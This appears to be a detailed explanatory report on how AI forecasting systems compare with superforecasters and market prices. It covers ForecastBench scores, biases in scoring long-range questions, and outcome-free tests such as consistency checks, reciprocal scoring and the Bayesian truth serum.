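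The index can change even when the forecasts don't, so comparing scores from different months is misleading. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the average error of the price rose by 37% as more questions settled, yet they were 0.017 better than the price on both dates. The best AI system in April had a market index of 75.8, about 0.002 worse than the price. In August, Cassi AI's system had 76.6, or 0.022 better than the price. The drift in the index therefore didn't produce the AI's rise past the superforecasters on market questions.

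After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute also corrected its claim that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score. On a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The leaderboard order is unaffected because the Institute averages the squared errors before taking the square root.

### The July 2026 finding

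The top system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several language models. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the gap between this system and the superforecasters, so chance could easily explain the gap. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

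As in the Metaculus contests, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish parity. The Institute wrote only that the systems had "likely" reached it, and considered the evidence more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that its comparison depends on superforecasts from 2024 and becomes less reliable with time, and that the results could shift as more questions settle.

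Cassi's system was the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Early positions there can be short-lived. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April.

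The finding fits the earlier trend. In January, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) projected from past progress that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, published a reply titled *Not So Fast* eight days after the Institute's announcement. The company objected that the Institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with one set of human forecasts made two years earlier. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers hadn't asked.

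The age of the human forecasts does not in itself make the comparison unfair, because the superforecasters predicted events after July 2024 using the information available at the time. But superforecasters may have improved since then, especially by using AI. The comparison also depends on market prices being as hard to beat now as they were in 2024. The benchmark underrates newer systems if AI traders have made prices more accurate, since beating the market by 0.02 then takes more skill, but it overrates them if its recent questions come from less active markets.

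Dominus tested one part of this assumption. Forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a forecaster who gets more of those questions could have an advantage. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The complaint that people worked alone only partly applies to the Institute's study. Karger and colleagues gave each of 39 superforecasters 20 questions over nine days. From about halfway through, the participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts. That is still much less teamwork than in the Good Judgment Project, whose elite teams worked together for months.

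The complaint about time pressure is stronger. Of the 200 questions, 90 came from markets and 110 from datasets, and each dataset question needed eight probabilities. A typical set of 20 questions therefore required about 97 probabilities. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, while Good Judgment says even its basic commercial projects use at least 16. A larger panel with more time would probably have done better, though nobody has measured how much better on these questions.

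Good Judgment also objected to some of the market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from a sports or climate database, so they are not much like the problems its clients bring. The benchmark has some questions closer to strategy, such as the one on India and Pakistan, but it asks only for probabilities on yes-or-no questions, and the company's clients more often want a range of possible outcomes. The Institute planned to add questions of that kind in autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions.

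These objections concern the benchmark's relevance to clients, not the fairness of the comparison between people and AI. Good Judgment's point about preparation does affect fairness, because the superforecasters saw the dataset questions without preparation, whereas developers have since had two years to study the templates and sources. A team could build a separate statistical model for each database. That is a legitimate way to forecast riots in the Philippines, but it would not help much with a crisis that has no such data.

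Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small. It also said that professionals had led "by a large margin" in Metaculus's contests. But by summer 2026, the lead Wilson reported was too small to distinguish from chance. Those professionals are not the superforecasters in ForecastBench, but they faced the bots on the same new questions, so the result makes it less likely that the July finding depends mainly on the age of the human forecasts.

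Good Judgment proposed a new contest in which decision-makers would nominate the questions and everyone could keep updating their forecasts in public. This would address most of Good Judgment's objections and make the company's accuracy public.

### What does copying the price score?

An AI could also get a good score just by repeating the market price supplied with each question. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4.5 was nearly copying these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

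Dominus calculated what such a copier would score on market questions and called the result the copier line. These are the figures for August 2026:

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Price supplied ten days earlier | 70.9 |
| Institute's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
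| Institute's own model runs, without it | 51.5 |

The last two rows are medians. Without a price, these models scored little better than someone who always answers 50%. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better by submitting it unchanged. On the main leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than the supplied price would have.

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The post describes this as a comparison with the price forecasters were given, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Against the older price, each entry would look about 0.0076 better on average, so fewer would count as significantly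 worse. Many of the entries are also the same model with a different prompt, and the 527 appear to include runs that received no price.

The finding that nobody beat the market price also doesn't mean that Cassi and the superforecasters have no advantage over it, because the threshold for significance was very strict. With 527 tests, a single outstanding entry needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass. Dominus's method could not produce one below 0.0005, so no entry could have passed alone, however good it was. This limit didn't change the result, since the best p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters.

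Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve an ordinary, uncorrected test, which both would pass, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its human comparison before anyone had a score. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Dominus then tested the system largely on the results that had put it there. Its lead probably includes some luck, as with the winner of any large contest.

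Parity on market questions is uncertain in the same data. The 95% interval for the adjusted score is −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi. Combining these gives a rough 95% interval for the difference, in which Cassi could be anywhere from 0.020 worse to 0.029 better than the superforecasters. A gap of 0.02 is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

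### Does a forecast add anything to the price?

Scoring well above the copier line suggests that a forecaster is doing more than copying, but scoring near it doesn't prove copying. Dominus warns that a forecast can resemble the price for other reasons, and outside teams don't publish what their systems were shown. About half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and two competent forecasters will usually agree on those independently.

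Cassi and the superforecasters it was compared with both saw the market prices. One superforecaster wrote in an explanation that the market's 36% seemed about right.

Cassi's system first makes its own forecast and then compares it with the market price, according to Bastani and colleagues. If the two differ substantially, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In the version they describe, from around the end of 2025, this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The newer version leads the superforecasters by only 0.0047 on market questions, so if the step helps it as much, it would probably trail them without the step.

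A more direct way to measure what a forecast adds to the market price is to combine the two and see how much the prediction improves. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, does this for 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Adding a leading language model's forecast made almost no difference. If the price gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the combination would typically give it about 60.1%. With a superforecaster's forecast instead, it would be about 66%.

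The human figure is much less certain because it comes from a single round, with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The models were mostly the Institute's own runs, without the elaborate search systems that companies build. Entries from outside teams that did their own research seemed to add slightly more, but Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, considers that evidence fragile. A small gain would fit Alur and colleagues' finding that averaging the Bridgewater system's forecasts with market prices beat the market alone. The preprint therefore gives good reason to doubt that a general-purpose model adds much to a market price, but it doesn't settle whether Cassi does.

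### Interest rates and elections

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, this was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on the information available to the AI. The AI did about as well as the market. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

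That conclusion is plausible, but the test was small. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the period covers about fourteen decisions, many of them closely related. It is also sensible for a system to rely on a good market price, but such a system gives little extra help to someone who can already see the price.

Some evidence suggests that people do better. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* article, which found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's favourite example is the rate cut of September 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. This single case is weak evidence, because a 100% forecast gets a perfect score whenever the event happens, whether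 or not certainty was justified, and a 92% forecast would have scored only 0.0064 worse.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports another win, by 0.086 to 0.101 on 16 races. This result assumes a Democratic victory in Alaska, which was still undecided. Roughly three-quarters of the difference came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Democrats won all three, and the superforecasters had given them a better chance than Polymarket did. One correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of the lead. The published comparison did not include an AI system.

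### Forecasting without a price

Judging by ForecastBench, the best AI systems can probably use a market price about as well as a small panel of superforecasters can, and more cheaply. But governments often need forecasts where there is no market price, such as whether a particular general will stay loyal during a crisis. The Institute's own models scored about 16 index points lower without a price. Nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi's system or for superforecasters, so it is unclear which would lose more.

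In its next human round, the Institute could give superforecasters and AI systems the same new questions on the same day, supply the market price for a random half of the questions, and block access to prediction markets for the rest. The results with prices would show who makes better use of a market, while those without would be a much better guide to independent judgement, provided that both groups also avoided news reports that quote the odds.

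## Does skill on short questions carry over to slow ones?

A navy choosing its next submarines needs forecasts for the 2040s, but the best accuracy records cover much shorter periods. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project covered one to six months. Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals end within a season.

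Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts to score because his employer, the funder then called Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He found he could learn very little from most of them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use sometime between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

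Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, and there was rarely a baseline to compare their forecasts with. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but extending the existing trend might have been as accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever checked how their forecasts turned out.

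He also questioned the popular claim that Tetlock's 2005 book found experts' accuracy falls to chance about five years ahead. Accuracy fell, but by less than he had expected, and almost none of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote the book.

### Bombs and borders

After the last of the 25-year forecasts Tetlock had collected came due in 2022, he, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each year, they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes.

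The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. The rest were highly educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The base rates are the actual frequencies over each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
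| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Expertise helped people forecast the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Over 25 years, experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two topics differ because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand what makes borders move.

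A short record on slow events can understate skill as well as exaggerate it. After five years, only one of the 42 possible events had happened, so the nuclear experts scored no better than the base rate. After ten years, their error was a third of the base rate's.

How quickly skill fades also depends on the baseline. The forecasters' error on borders more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, but the base rate's error rose too, because more borders had changed. Their skill fell from about 33% to 12% relative to the base rate, but only from about 40% to 35% relative to a forecast of "no change".

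The evidence is thin. All the nuclear events came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well, and they acknowledge "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

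A single large event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts at 13%. No such use occurred, so the experts look better, though nobody can tell whether the risk was low or the world was lucky. If nuclear weapons had been used, the experts' average Brier score on nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

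Long forecasts also require a calculation that short ones don't. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it by less than this formula requires for longer periods, though the nuclear experts came closest. So someone who judges the next five years well can still get the next 25 wrong, but evaluators can spot this kind of inconsistency before any outcome is known.

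### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. One aim was to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about the risks up to 2100. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to settle.

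Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend extension.

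The correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks was close to zero, so the short-run scores don't yet favour either the people who consider the risks high or those who consider them low. Short-run skill may still help with long-term questions, but this can't be checked yet because the questions about 2100 haven't settled. With only 38 questions, luck also has a large effect on each person's score, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The next large batch of questions settles in 2030.

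The forecasters' most striking mistakes were about AI. The table shows the average chances they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

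The experts did better here, but that may be because specialists expect more from technology than outsiders do. In the same tournament, experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off.

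### A 5% forecast that came true

Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved by then. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. The 5% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible.

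Alexander doesn't quote the wording of the question, and on this subject the wording can reverse the result. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems. Both groups' median answer was about 20% by 2030. In the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland gives 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

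Mayland's 2% forecast mostly reflected the question's resolution rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. To count by 2027, a solution had to be published before the end of 2025. Mayland will therefore probably get an almost perfect score for 2027, although AI helped solve two of the problems in 2026. The 2030 question could still resolve as "yes", but probably not before late 2028. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize.

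Metaculus has a third version, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, which opened in October 2024. It requires that an AI solve the problem while "operating independently" and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance before 2030. Several mathematicians coordinated the AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem but didn't contribute as subject experts, so a judge would have to decide whether the agents operated independently.

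Some experts told Alexander that such misses aren't a sign of any problem with forecasting AI progress. One miss certainly doesn't have to be, and people remember the breakthrough that happened but forget the others that forecasters correctly called unlikely.

A series of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to bad luck. The four AI outcomes in the existential-risk tournament weren't independent, since faster AI progress made all of them more likely. If they had been, the superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. Even when outcomes are linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which they put at 2.3%, so the superforecasters were either very unlucky or underestimated how fast AI would progress.

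Other forecasters did better, and some expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in its survey were about right on two difficult benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, which tests hacking ability, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

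The same AI systems can be ahead of a forecast about a benchmark and far behind one about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular projections of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projections were more than 30 times too high for the companies' real work.

### Are AI forecasters less accurate over longer periods?

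Almost no direct evidence exists about AI forecasts for several years ahead. ForecastBench held its first round in July 2024, so none of its forecasts for more than about two and a half years ahead could have reached their deadlines by December 2026. Any system released in 2026 has a record of less than a year.

AI's advantage may shrink on slower questions. Some of it comes from reading the news quickly and checking many markets at once, which helps more a week before an event than ten years before. Few long-range questions have an active market whose price a system could use.

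Slow questions aren't always less predictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, so even an excellent forecaster can't do much better than a simple model. By contrast, someone who fully understood both AI and economics might be able to say with near certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, a better reasoner could have a larger advantage on that question than on next week's match. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that any current system understands either subject well enough.

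### The questions that settle first

A developer who doesn't want to wait five years may score only the long-range questions that have already settled. This severely biases the sample toward "yes" outcomes, because a question asking whether something will happen by a certain date can settle as "yes" on the day it happens but usually can't settle as "no" until the deadline.

Suppose 100 such questions have five-year deadlines, and eight of the events happen each year. One forecaster gives every event a 90% chance, and another gives every event 40%, which is the true overall rate.

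| End of | Settled "yes" | Settled "no" | Score for always 90% | Score for always 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Year 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Year 5 | 40 | 60 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The first forecaster looks almost perfect for four years, but at the deadline turns out to be about twice as bad as someone who always answers 50%. The bias runs the other way for questions about whether something will last, such as a ceasefire. These questions can settle early only if it breaks down, so forecasters who expect everything to collapse look best early on.

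Real data sets have this problem. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had settled unambiguously, and any of those 69 with a horizon of more than six years must have settled early. On ForecastBench, only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 counted as settled two years later. The other 33 probably include many with distant deadlines.

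Comparing forecasts with the market price doesn't remove the bias. If the price is 30%, a forecaster says 40%, and the event happens early, the forecaster beats the market by 0.13. Someone who always forecast ten points above the price would beat the market on every early "yes", even if the prices were perfectly calibrated.

Early scoring may also exaggerate how badly people underestimated AI. The best result on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast can be proven too low before its deadline but not too high. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. If progress had been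 slower than expected, Cotra would have had little reason to write about it in March.

The same applies to Todd (2026), whose *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* came out in October and included some of his own forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. He may well be right about the ranking. The Olympiad question in the existential-risk tournament has the same bias. It asked for the year AI would win gold, so it could be among the first questions to settle only because AI won early.

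### Correcting for early settlement

The simplest correction is to wait until a deadline has passed and then score every question with that deadline, including those that settled early. Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar rule for backtests. In the example above, this means publishing nothing about the five-year forecasts until the end of year five.

Forecasters can provide evidence sooner by giving a separate probability for each year. At the end of year one, all 100 one-year forecasts settle, eight as "yes" and 92 as "no". A forecaster who said 8% for each gets a score of about 0.07, while one who said 90% gets about 0.75. The scores now rank the two forecasters correctly, but only on one-year forecasts.

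Survival methods use the questions that are still open. Medical researchers developed these methods for studies in which many patients are still alive when the study ends. Leaving those patients out would make a treatment look deadlier than it is, so they count each patient for as long as that patient was observed. A scorer can do the same with forecasts by counting, for each year, how many of the questions open at the start of the year settled as "yes" during it.

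Suppose the two forecasters in the example gave only five-year probabilities, and the scorer assumes the risk is the same every year. A 90% chance over five years then implies about a 37% chance each year, and 40% implies about 10%. The first forecaster should expect about 37 events in year one, and the second about 10. Eight occurred, so the first forecaster's exaggeration is obvious four years before the deadline.

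Assuming constant risk can be unfair to a forecaster. Someone forecasting a change of government may expect it at an election in year five and think the risk before then is tiny. Asking for yearly probabilities at the start is better than guessing them afterwards. The scorer also has to check for cancelled questions, which can distort these methods as they do other scores.

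## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

A government choosing a forecasting system may not want to wait even a year for its forecasts to resolve. Researchers have therefore devised tests that need no outcome, or only an early one. These tests check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another, how they compare with people's forecasts, and whether the system predicts early events that bear on the long-range question. They identify bad forecasters more reliably than good ones.

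### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that country A will test a nuclear weapon by 2040, a 30% chance that country B will, and an 80% chance that at least one of them will. These forecasts contradict each other, because the chance of at least one test can't be more than 70%, the sum of the first two.

A trader could exploit the mistake. Treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. The trader buys the contracts on A and B for 70 cents in total and sells the contract on "A or B" for 80 cents. That leaves 10 cents in hand, which the trader keeps whatever happens:

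| Outcome | Trader collects | Trader pays out | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country tests | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| One country tests | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Both countries test | $2 | $1 | $1.10 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks of this kind and measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In the paper's market, prices move as the trader buys, which makes mistakes near 0% and 100% count for more. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01, which the paper counts as a failure. Giving 89% and 1% scores about 0.06, although both totals are ten points away from 100%.

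The checks covered eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier. One of the strongest, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave inconsistent forecasts for an event and its opposite more than half the time.

The more inconsistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. The most reliable checks involved conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a system that gives a ceasefire a 20% chance, and elections a 50% chance if there is a ceasefire, should give a 10% chance to both happening. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 with the Brier score. The check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with a correlation of at least 0.60 on questions from forecasting platforms but a negative correlation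 on questions written from news articles.

This pattern arises partly because more capable models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on a general test of college-level knowledge also predicted the Brier scores, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions. Consistency predicted the scores somewhat better than the test did, but the researchers tested few forecasters, and all the questions settled within months. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028, which could show whether the pattern holds over several years.

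### Consistent but wrong

Someone who always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten checks, including the one on an event and its opposite. They would fail the conditional check, because 50% for one event and 50% for a second given the first imply 25% for both happening, not 50%. But a forecaster who firmly believes a false theory can pass all ten. For example, an analyst who wrongly believes that a regime is about to collapse can give consistent probabilities for the collapse, a subsequent civil war and the number of refugees.

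A developer can also remove inconsistencies without improving the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to related questions until a trader could no longer profit from them. The model became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, generated related questions for each, and had the model answer every question separately. They then tried several ways of reconciling the answers. The last column of the table covers sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen, so the probabilities should add to 100%.

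| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

The least accurate of these methods tied for first on consistency. The trained model did best because the reasoning often contained information missing from the probabilities. Without access to the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%.

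A consistency test is more informative when the evaluator asks related questions separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested were highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. But a model that sees all the outcomes together can make its probabilities add up, and staying consistent across separate questions is harder.

### Predicting what skilled forecasters will say

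Another approach is reciprocal scoring, in which an organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, your best guess at their median is your best guess at the truth.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,284 members of the public. In early June 2021, the participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the outcomes, another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery.

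Lower scores in this table are better, and the units are standard deviations of the lottery group's scores.

| What the prizes rewarded | Median error: best guesses | Median error: full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two groups with an incentive to be accurate did about equally well on best guesses (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. The group rewarded for outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03) on the measure in the last column, which uses five points from each person's range of likely values. But this measure favours narrow ranges even when a wide one would be more honest, because it penalises the distance of every point from the outcome. Judging by the median answers, the group rewarded for outcomes gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions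 and equally narrow ones on the other two. Its better score may therefore be weak evidence of who knew more.

The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to try, but it can't show that the panel would be right about events decades away. In the researchers' other study, conducted in the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. They ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83), but their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. The policy rankings may still have been right, but these misses show that forecasters who agree closely can be badly wrong about a related question.

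Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people can exploit the method. Friends in opposite groups could coordinate their answers, or everyone could save effort by giving the most obvious number. Forecasters who think the other group is too optimistic also have an incentive to report optimistic forecasts too. Seven of the 19 participants who answered a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

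Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language has no reason to use it if the other group won't see it. If each person in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 28% in a group of 12 but only 0.5% in a group of 50.

This makes reciprocal scoring unsuitable for detecting an AI that is better than people. Suppose the superforecasters' median forecast for each of a set of events is 20%, the AI's forecast is 60%, and 60% of the events happen. The AI's Brier score will be 0.24 and the superforecasters' will be 0.40. But until the outcomes are known, the AI will appear worse, and it could get a higher reward by forecasting 20%. Agreement with people is also weak evidence of ability when the AI may have had access to their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn in their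 paper on testing pitfalls that forecasts from public platforms can reach a model through its training data or its searches.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring needs a panel that people already trust. Other methods of peer prediction, which score people's answers against one another's, don't need one. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

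Answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average, meaning an average of the logarithms. Each person also loses points for predicting the split inaccurately.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 specialists whether a country will have nuclear weapons by 2040, and 30 say yes. Each of the 30 expects 40% of the group to say yes, while each of the other 70 expects 20% to. The geometric averages of the predictions are 24.6% for "yes" and 73.4% for "no". "Yes" was more common than predicted, so it scores ln(30 ÷ 24.6), or about 0.198.

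| Answer | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.198 | −0.022 | +0.176 |
| No | −0.047 | −0.028 | −0.075 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion therefore usually expect it to be more common than others do. They expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is, so they expect to score best by stating it. The mathematical proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and expect each other to be honest.

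An honest answer can still be wrong. If a forged document had misled all 30 specialists who said yes, their scores would be the same.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a language model not to change its answers just because users disagreed, treating many answers from the same model as the group of respondents. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training made the model more likely to keep the answers it would give without pressure. This helps only if those answers are mostly right, which is a safer assumption for established facts than for events in 2040.

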